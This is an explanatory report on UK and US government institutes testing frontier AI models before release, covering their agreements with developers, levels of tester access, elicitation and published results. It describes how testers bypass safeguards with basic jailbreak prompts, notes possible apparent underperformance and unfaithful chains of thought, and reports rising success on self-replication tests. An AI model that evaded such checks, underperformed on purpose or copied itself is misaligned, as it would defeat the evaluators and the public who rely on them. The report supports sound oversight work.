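# Government testing of frontier AI models before release: the UK and US agreements with developers

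## What a testing agreement covers and where it falls in a model's life

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model by outsiders before its developer releases it to the public. The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, from companies such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude). Developers take part voluntarily, often under a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement to cooperate that normally creates no enforceable duty. The developer gives the institute access to an unreleased model, and the institute's staff look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it.

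### The two institutes

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. Its early agenda was wide, and an account of its methods (AI Safety Institute, 2024) covers weapons, hacking and a study of biased career advice. In that study, a language model recommended diplomacy as a career for a teenager who liked French and history 93% of the time when told the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when told they were less affluent.

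In February 2025 the UK government renamed the body the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials, and narrowed its work. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would add a team on criminal misuse. In July 2026 ministers broke up its parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

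Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. In August 2024 it signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced. It could consult a taskforce of defence, energy, health and security agencies about weapons and critical infrastructure, and the taskforce had more than ten member agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

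Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name but keeping the testing role and the place inside NIST. Its tasks, set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also include assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

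By October 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage it that spring. The centre still belonged to the Commerce Department in November, but its officials had been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

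Neither institute can block a release. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute described itself as a "secondary check" and not a regulator, said it was not responsible for developers' release decisions, and said it did not aim to designate any system as safe. It also cannot require developers to give it access to a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that it depends on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation would change this. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to the same view in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British AI law and policy, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and to restrict or halt their deployment. The American centre's 2025 remit also rests on voluntary agreements and contains no power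 to license or refuse a model.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer with such an agreement builds a new model. During training, engineers run enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. They save copies, called checkpoints, along the way.

Once a checkpoint works well enough, the company's staff can start using it, for instance to write code or run experiments. This internal use can begin long before the public hears of the model, and some models are never used outside the company.

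The developer then prepares the model for the public by training it to refuse harmful requests and adding classifiers, which are separate filters that screen what users type and what the model answers. These measures, together with monitoring of users, are the model's safeguards. The company often keeps a version without the refusal training, which testers call the "helpful-only" model.

Some developers release a model in two steps. The first is release to trusted partners, which are selected organisations that receive the model before the public or instead of it. The second step is general release, when anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface.

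Government testing usually falls near the end of this sequence, when the model is almost finished and close to launch. UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. By comparison, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

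A week does not buy much by the institute's own reckoning. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its staff divide their work into tiers:

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days to run; 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored prompting, new attacks, some work by human experts | 1–2 weeks |
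| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes trials with human users | Several weeks |

The tiers run in order because a worrying result in one triggers the next. A testing window of under a week therefore leaves time for little beyond the light tier. To save time, the institute writes and reviews its experiments and drafts the format of its results before it receives the model.

Testing earlier would help, but the model tested may differ from the one released. The institute has considered doing most of its work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release, but it is still unclear how similar the proxy must be. Charnock and colleagues raise the same problem with the 20-day standard, since a model can change a good deal in the last month before release.

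Late testing also misses the earlier stages. Employees may have been working with the model for weeks before outsiders see it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on training and internal use among the ten gaps it identified. The AI Security Institute wrote that a more sophisticated scheme would test a model throughout its life: when it outperforms the previous best model during training, when the developer later adds a tool such as web search, and when outsiders discover new ways to draw out its abilities.

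### Levels of access

How much testers can learn about a model, such as whether it can break into a certain kind of computer system, depends heavily on what the developer lets them access.

With ordinary queries, the tester types requests and reads the answers, as a customer would. Specialists call this black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. If the model produces a working attack, the tester knows it can do so. If it refuses, the tester learns only that the safeguards held against that wording, not whether the model could have produced the attack.

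A version with reduced safeguards removes most of that ambiguity. The developer supplies the helpful-only model or switches off the classifiers, and the tester tries again. If the model still fails, that suggests it lacks the ability or the tester did poor work. The tester then runs the same tasks on the public version to measure how much the safeguards hold back.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A tester who can read these steps can check whether a model failed because it misread the task, got stuck on a broken tool, or had a workable plan and declined to carry it out. Charnock and colleagues value this access because it helps to distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from real limits on what the model can do. The chain of thought is not conclusive evidence, since the written steps may not match the computation behind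 the answer.

Testers who know how a developer's safeguards work can target weak points instead of guessing, so testing gives a better idea of how the safeguards would hold up against a skilled, well-informed attacker. A developer might disclose only a list of its filters, or also their error rates and the thresholds at which they activate, or might let testers probe a classifier directly.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on data the tester chooses, here perhaps worked examples of break-ins. It can bring out abilities that no prompt had revealed, and so gives a better estimate of the most the model could do. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as grey-box access, along with seeing the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. A tester can use those probabilities to estimate how likely a rare answer is without drawing thousands of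 samples.

Full access to a model's weights, called white-box access, lets a tester read and alter the model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers have used these methods to find dangerous abilities that questioning the model had missed. The developer can provide this access without handing over a copy, either by keeping the weights on its own servers and offering the tools through an interface or by inviting testers on site.

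Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. A helpful-only model could assist a malicious tester, a leaked account of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers, and output probabilities alone can reveal a model's size and design. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. The AI Security Institute asks for both versions of the model, safeguards it can switch on and off, the ability to fine-tune, and regular talks with the developer's engineers that cover the company's own test results. It does not ask for the weights. It also wants guarantees that the developer will not log its queries, because a company that could read the test questions could prepare a model for them.

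### Capability, safeguards and elicitation

These levels of access serve two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. A safeguard evaluation measures how well those safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. In an early capability test, the AI Safety Institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In early safeguard testing with the company Faculty AI, it found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and that more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours. A highly capable model with strong safeguards might pose similar risks at release to a weak model with none, but it becomes dangerous once someone bypasses its safeguards.

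Question sets are the cheapest capability test. To test hacking, UK AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. The model works as an agent, taking one action after another with software tools. Experts also probe models by hand. In the most expensive studies, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine.

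In all of these, the score depends on elicitation, the work of prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows its full ability. Testers reword instructions, adjust settings, fine-tune the model, and build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it retry after errors. A model's ceiling is the best score that any such set-up could achieve. Testers try only some set-ups, so their best score is normally a lower bound on the ceiling.

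Testing a model with too few attempts can greatly understate what it can do. Pass@N is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. For *p* = 5%, this is 5% with one attempt, about 40% with ten and about 92% with fifty. A hurried tester would probably record a failure on a task where a patient attacker would probably succeed, since the attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked and keep trying until one does.

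Scores can also be too high if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. Its staff still regard underestimation as a serious problem, and wrote that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to measure the most a model can do. Similarly, in safeguard evaluations, a successful attack proves a weakness, but a week without one shows only that those testers did not find a way in with the access they had. This is a good reason to doubt any certificate of safety, and the AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for independent tests to provide one.

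How well a particular test serves as a check on a developer therefore depends on what access the testers had, what anyone published, and what changed because of the test. There is often little information about the last two. UK AISI publishes only a selection of its results and keeps its methods confidential. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Changes are even harder to trace because the testers report to the developer in private. A launch that goes ahead on schedule looks the same to an outsider whether the testers found nothing, found a flaw that engineers fixed overnight, or gave a warning that the company ignored.

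## The UK institute's access to unreleased models since 2023

The British government secured a promise of early access to AI models before it had set up the institute. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and got each of them to agree that a new government taskforce could test their models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". His staff had negotiated that wording with the companies but not the technical details, and they were still trying to work out what the promise covered.

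UK officials first asked the companies for the models' weights. The companies considered this unacceptable, since the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would soon want the same. Officials dropped the request when they realised that a chat interface was enough for the tests they had in mind, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

The companies could still watch tests that ran on their own computers. In the compromise that TIME describes, they agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that a model that gives detailed experimental advice on the harmless virus can do the same for the dangerous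 one.

### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 brought in more governments and companies. On its second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The meeting produced a statement by the British chair, which appears in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants called it critical for the risks of new models to be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed", and agreed that external tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed".

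No company promised in the statement to hand over a model, and the statement sets no deadline, length of test or level of access. It makes governments responsible for ensuring that outsiders test the models "developed within their countries", which for most of these companies meant the United States.

Sunak (2023) went further in public that day. *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released" and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, described a plan to test models before and after deployment. It quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as looking forward to "partnering closely" with the new institute.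 Listeners to the speech would have expected the institute to test the next major models before launch, but the written statement did not oblige anyone to allow this.

### The first models and the first published results

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released models without first giving the institute access, and that only Google DeepMind had shared a model before release. The *AI Safety Newsletter*, published by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, relayed the companies' replies. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model available to the public. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. People at other laboratories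 worried about leaks of trade secrets and delays to launches.

It was harder to establish whether the companies had broken a promise. Readers of the newsletter objected that nobody had published the text of one. Its writers replied that the companies had not denied making a promise when reporters asked, so there had probably been a verbal agreement, and the companies had violated its spirit. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the blog AI Lab Watch, suspected in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024) that the press and the government had both read too much into the Bletchley session, which he called "devoid of specific commitments". He was right about the Bletchley text, but TIME's later account of the Downing Street meeting suggests that at least three companies had agreed in person to early access months before the summit.

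Clark's point about difficulty also drew a response from a commenter on Stein-Perlman's article, who had been on the testers' side of an earlier exercise with Anthropic. The commenter recalled real trouble, because the company was rebuilding its systems at the time and kept changing the testers' contacts. But once a developer had the set-up in place, the commenter said, sharing a model was "a button you click".

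In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that the institute had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. He did not name the model, but it was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later identified as one of the models the institute had tested before launch. Two people with knowledge of that test told the magazine that the institute had found no significant risks beyond those already known.

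The first detailed results the institute published, also in May 2024, covered only models that were already public. Its staff tested five of them and hid their identities behind colours: Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* gives the scores:

- On more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, most models did about as well as human experts, who had web access and up to an hour for each question.
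- On hacking exercises, the best models solved more than half of 83 problems written for high-school students but made little progress on 12 written for university students.
- On software tasks that take an expert less than an hour, two models succeeded 20–40% of the time. No model finished a task from the longer set, which could take an expert more than four hours.

The safeguards performed worst. The testers used fairly basic attacks, sent as ordinary queries, and every model they attacked complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not noticeably reduce accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably accurate too. The institute sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

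### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024

A month later, Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that it had recently given the new model to UK AISI for evaluation before deployment, which it had not done for Claude 3, and that the institute had completed its tests. The institute confirmed this to the news service MLex. In *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, Hersey (2024) called the Claude 3.5 Sonnet submission a rare move because it was understood to be only the second model that any company had submitted.

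UK AISI also passed its results to US AISI, which did not have its own agreement with Anthropic until August. It did so under a memorandum that the British and American governments had signed in April. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* set out the terms, under which the two institutes would test models jointly and share research, staff and access to models.

The public learned much less. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, a short technical document released at launch, said that the institute had tested a "near-final model". It did not give the length of the test, the version's safeguards or any of the institute's findings. The institute told Hersey that it would publish part of the results at some point.

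There is also no sign that the test affected the release. Anthropic used its own tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and autonomous work to class the model at level 2 on its safety scale, meaning that it posed no risk of catastrophic harm. If the model had crossed one of the company's thresholds, Anthropic planned to convene a council of its own staff and outside experts to decide whether to test further or add protections. It did not mention a role for the institute in that decision.

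Stein-Perlman doubted that the institute could have learned much. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), he inferred that the institute "only got maximally shallow access", roughly what a customer gets. He thought Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had given any. Anthropic had also described its techniques for getting answers out of a model trained to refuse as "internal", which suggested that the institute did not have them. Users with more time and better methods might therefore find dangerous abilities that the institute had missed.

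He contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside groups turn off the safety filters on Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, Google's technical report, which a commenter quoted under Stein-Perlman's earlier article, describes those groups as academic, civil-society and commercial organisations and does not mention governments, which weakens the comparison. His inference from Anthropic's silence is reasonable but not conclusive, because both sides kept most details of these tests private. Irving later gave it some support when he told TIME that, at the institute's current level of access, some of the experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour could be done only inside the companies. His statement makes it very unlikely that the institute had access to the weights, but does not show whether Anthropic had reduced the safeguards.

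By November 2024 the institute had evaluated 16 models, and TIME counted at least three that the institute had tested before launch: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. That autumn it also tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its US counterpart, and this time the two institutes published their findings.

### What the memoranda promise

In 2025 the government put its relations with the three companies into writing, though the texts contain little about testing. The UK and Anthropic signed the first, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), in February. Much of it concerns public services and the economy, including the use of AI to help citizens find government information online. On the institute, the parties wrote only that they would "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems,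 without mentioning unreleased models.

The government signed another memorandum with OpenAI in July and a third with Google DeepMind in December. The third, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), comes closer to a promise than the other two. Google DeepMind agrees to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information on emerging security risks and on signs that AI progress is accelerating. The agreement lasts 36 months.

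"Priority" is the same word that Sunak's staff had struggled to interpret in 2023, and the memorandum does not define it. Access on the day of release, or generous use of a model already on sale, would arguably satisfy the text. Stricter wording would have been hard to enforce anyway, because the Anthropic and Google DeepMind memoranda are both, by their own terms, "voluntary, not legally binding". The institute also signed a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind that December. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* described model testing as existing work on which the new partnership would build, so the testing did not depend on either document.

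The institute has received more access than these texts require. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, a 2026 commentary from a Washington think tank, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that have given it models before deployment. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Such access can also depend on the US government, which asked that year for models to be withheld from the UK.

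### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, initially labelled "experimental", without publishing details of its safety testing. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of violating international pledges on safe AI development. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and the signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital-rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent" and asked Google to clarify its commitment. According to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* (2025), a forum post about TIME's report, the magazine also established that Google DeepMind had not given UK AISI the model before release.

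Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that UK AISI was among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5. This reply did not address the complaint about timing, since a test after release cannot inform the decision to release.

The parliamentarians had a strong case that Google had ignored what Sunak announced at Bletchley, but a weaker one that it had broken its written promise. At a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to assess the risks of their models, including before deployment. On outside tests, they said only that they "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The text gives a company's home government as one example of an external evaluator, and Google's is the US government. One commenter under Stein-Perlman's 2024 article had already called this language "quite soft".

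The label "experimental" made it less clear when a model counted as released. A developer can argue that a model is still a trial version, and that the duties tied to release do not yet apply, even when millions of people can use it. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported worries among civil-society groups that Google DeepMind was failing in its commitments through a "novel way to release new models".

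Google DeepMind seems to have given the institute access to Gemini 3 before its release. In January 2026 a parliamentary question cited that access and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same access to their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say, answering that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", for commercial and security reasons, and that the institute aimed to publish results where it could (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

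### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The institute's largest publication of results combines many models and names few of its subjects. The first edition of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* appeared in December 2025 and draws on two years of tests of more than 30 frontier systems. It covers models released up to October 2025, and so none of the models of 2026. Its figures show fast progress:

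| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% completed (early 2024) | 50% completed |
| Length of hacking task that models can complete half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% completed (late 2023) | Over 40% completed |
| Simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers | 5% success (2023) | 60% success |
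| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the PhD-level experts' score (2022) | 60% above it |

The experts answered only 38% of the biology questions correctly, so the 60% higher score in the last row is about 61%. In a more practical study, people without a scientific background were asked to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete a hacking task that normally requires more than ten years of experience.

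The institute measured how much expert effort it took to break a model's defences against certain kinds of malicious request. The effort differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

These figures are useful to a minister who wants to know how fast AI is advancing, but of little use to someone deciding whether to trust a particular model. The AI Security Institute states that its purpose is to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Many of its charts trace the best score achieved so far, so a model that set no record does not affect the line. The headline trends do not let a reader follow one model from test to test, as the May 2024 results did. Those results showed that the Green model was weak at software tasks and unusually willing to answer harmful questions.

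If a developer has announced that the institute tested its model's safeguards in this period, readers can still infer that the institute found a weakness in them, because it found one in every system it tested. They can also infer that no other model beat the best score on the same test, though a model might have done so with better elicitation.

The headline figures do not separate tests done before release from those done afterwards, or show which weaknesses a developer fixed before launch. For example, the fortyfold difference in safeguards could reflect one company's improvement over six months or a gap between two companies, and a customer choosing between models would need to know which.

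## The US agreements of August 2024 and their extension in 2026

On 29 August 2024 US AISI announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. It did not publish the texts, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from that short announcement. The United States started with written agreements, whereas the UK obtained spoken promises of early access in 2023 and published written agreements only in 2025.

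According to NIST, US AISI would receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. It would also do joint research with each company on how to measure a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. It planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. US AISI had previously depended on British results, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, but could now expect to receive the next model itself.

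### The terms NIST withheld

NIST would not release the memoranda, and a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. That could explain withholding a launch date or a model's technical details, but a competitor would seem to gain little from knowing whether the government may publish its findings.

Much of the value of the US agreements depends on terms that have not been made public, such as how long before release the government gets access to a model and whether the company must supply a version with its safeguards off. UK AISI needs one to two weeks for a standard round of tests, but a company could honour a promise of access "prior to" release by handing over a model the day before.

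If a company can veto the publication of test results, the public will mostly hear good news and cannot tell a bad result from a test that never took place. But a company has a reason to hand over less or to stop taking part if the institute can publish whatever it finds. A compromise would let the company remove trade secrets and dangerous details but not the conclusions.

Someone has to decide which models count as "major", because developers often release upgrades, cheaper versions and specialised models. The first model the parties tested jointly with the UK was an upgrade that kept its predecessor's name, so they read the word fairly broadly at least once. But the announcement ties access to "public release", so on a plain reading it does not cover a model that the developer keeps for its own staff.

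### From US AISI to CAISI

The memoranda remained in effect after the change of president. At an awards ceremony in May 2025, shortly before he renamed the institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies wanted "a place to go" to ask whether someone had checked a model. He added that "we're not going to regulate it". ETCentric reported both remarks in *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

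Testing continued under the new name. In September 2025, CyberScoop reported that the work with OpenAI had expanded to newer products, including its AI agents. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* described both companies' collaborations with the British and American institutes as ongoing.

Sometime before May 2026, the centre renegotiated its agreements. The new versions reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson confirming that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Neither NIST nor the spokesperson described the changes.

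The wording of the two announcements suggests a shift in emphasis. In 2024 NIST wrote about "AI safety research" and credited President Biden's executive order. In 2026 it wrote about national security and did not use the word "safety". It also added the aim of informing the government about "the state of international AI competition". The new text leaves out UK AISI, though the US and UK institutes were still working together that summer.

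### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This brought the number of developers with a publicly known agreement to five, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The basic terms resemble those of 2024 and cover testing before public release, assessment afterwards and joint research. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft also announced a partnership with the British institute.

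The government had reasons to want more access that spring. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. The day before the agreements were announced, the press reported that the administration was considering an order requiring new models to get clearance before release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news article on the agreements, called them a "sharp reversal" of the White House's hands-off policy and noted that the administration had not disclosed their details either.

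NIST explained more about how the testing works than it had in 2024. It said developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that some models arrive with their safeguards intact. NIST did not say who decides. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to similar terms in 2024. They may have, but NIST's announcement that year did not mention safeguards. The article is weak evidence because it also describes the government's testing taskforce as new when it was about a year and a half old.

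The agreements also "support testing in classified environments", which are computer systems and rooms that the government has approved for secret material. British testers had promised to keep classified information out of the models. In a classified setting, testers could use such information and check a model's answers against secret records, for example to find out whether its description of a nuclear weapon part is correct. But they could not publish such a result, and might not be able to explain it to company engineers who lack a security clearance.

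CAISI's remit is still to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. For classified tests it presumably relies on other agencies, which it reaches through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), the taskforce that US AISI set up in November 2024 and chaired. NIST listed the founding members as the Department of Defense (including its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA)), the Department of Homeland Security (including its cybersecurity agency), the Department of Energy (including ten national laboratories) and the National Institutes of Health.

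The members develop tests together, assess risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises, in which specialists act as attackers. Their remit includes nuclear, chemical and biological security, as well as conventional military capabilities. A standards agency has few experts on these subjects, but the Department of Energy's laboratories, for example, design nuclear weapons.

Under the 2026 agreements, evaluators "from across government" may take part in a test. A developer that gives CAISI a model with its safeguards off may therefore also be showing it to the NSA, which breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work and has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The arrangement thus differs from giving a product to a neutral laboratory, though this is not necessarily a reason to refuse.

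The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that on 11 May, six days after the announcement's release, the link led to an error page, and later to CAISI's own site. Copies saved on the day of release preserve the text. The department did not explain the removal, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that July by the AI policy publication Transformer.

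The agreements seem to have continued. Two sources familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models, and Reuters wrote in October that the centre had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

### More than 40 evaluations

NIST wrote in the same announcement that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations by May 2026, "including on state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". That is about two a month if the count starts with the memoranda of August 2024.

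The figure of 40 is hard to interpret. In the sentence before it, NIST listed tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", and the 40 could include all of these. NIST did not define an evaluation, so a week of hacking, biology and chemistry tests on one model might count as one or as three. UK AISI, with a much larger staff, based its trends report on tests of more than 30 systems over two years, so CAISI's total probably includes some light tests or several tests of the same model.

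The centre has published very few of these results. Its only public reports on American models that it tested before release cover the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It wrote both with UK AISI in late 2024, when it was still US AISI. It has published no others since becoming CAISI, and none appears in NIST's running list of AI news, which extends to December 2026.

Over the same period it published five reports on Chinese models, all of them already available to the public when it tested them:

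- In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).
- That November it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*).
- In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).
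- In July it rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar at hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older (NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026)).
- Six days later it published a joint assessment with UK AISI of the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

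At most three of the five had appeared when NIST gave its figure of 40. Even if that total includes those three and the two American reports, the centre had kept more than 35 evaluations private. The companies have described some of this work themselves, but they chose what to disclose and how to word it.

The centre published a detailed assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights. In one test, the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

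In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The two institutes also listed the limits of their network test, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that was put there deliberately.

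To measure the American models' full ability, the testers switched off their system-level safeguards. The centre published some of the results in its report on the Chinese model Kimi K3, for comparison. The two models best at the network attack completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. The centre has not published a separate report on either of them.

This imbalance could have innocent explanations. Anyone can download an open-weight model and publish what they find, while a developer that lends out an unreleased model will want a say in what is published. Assessing adversaries' systems is also part of the centre's remit. But an administration that wants to show America winning the AI race has an obvious interest in reports that put Chinese models months behind. If the memoranda were public, readers could see whether the companies or the government decided to keep the other results private.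 According to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June, but the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports both came out in July, so the halt was not complete.

### Money, staff and leadership

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer put the year's total at about $15 million, because the centre could also draw on half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By its count, UK AISI had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. ABC News left out the loan and put the American allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that the UK spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

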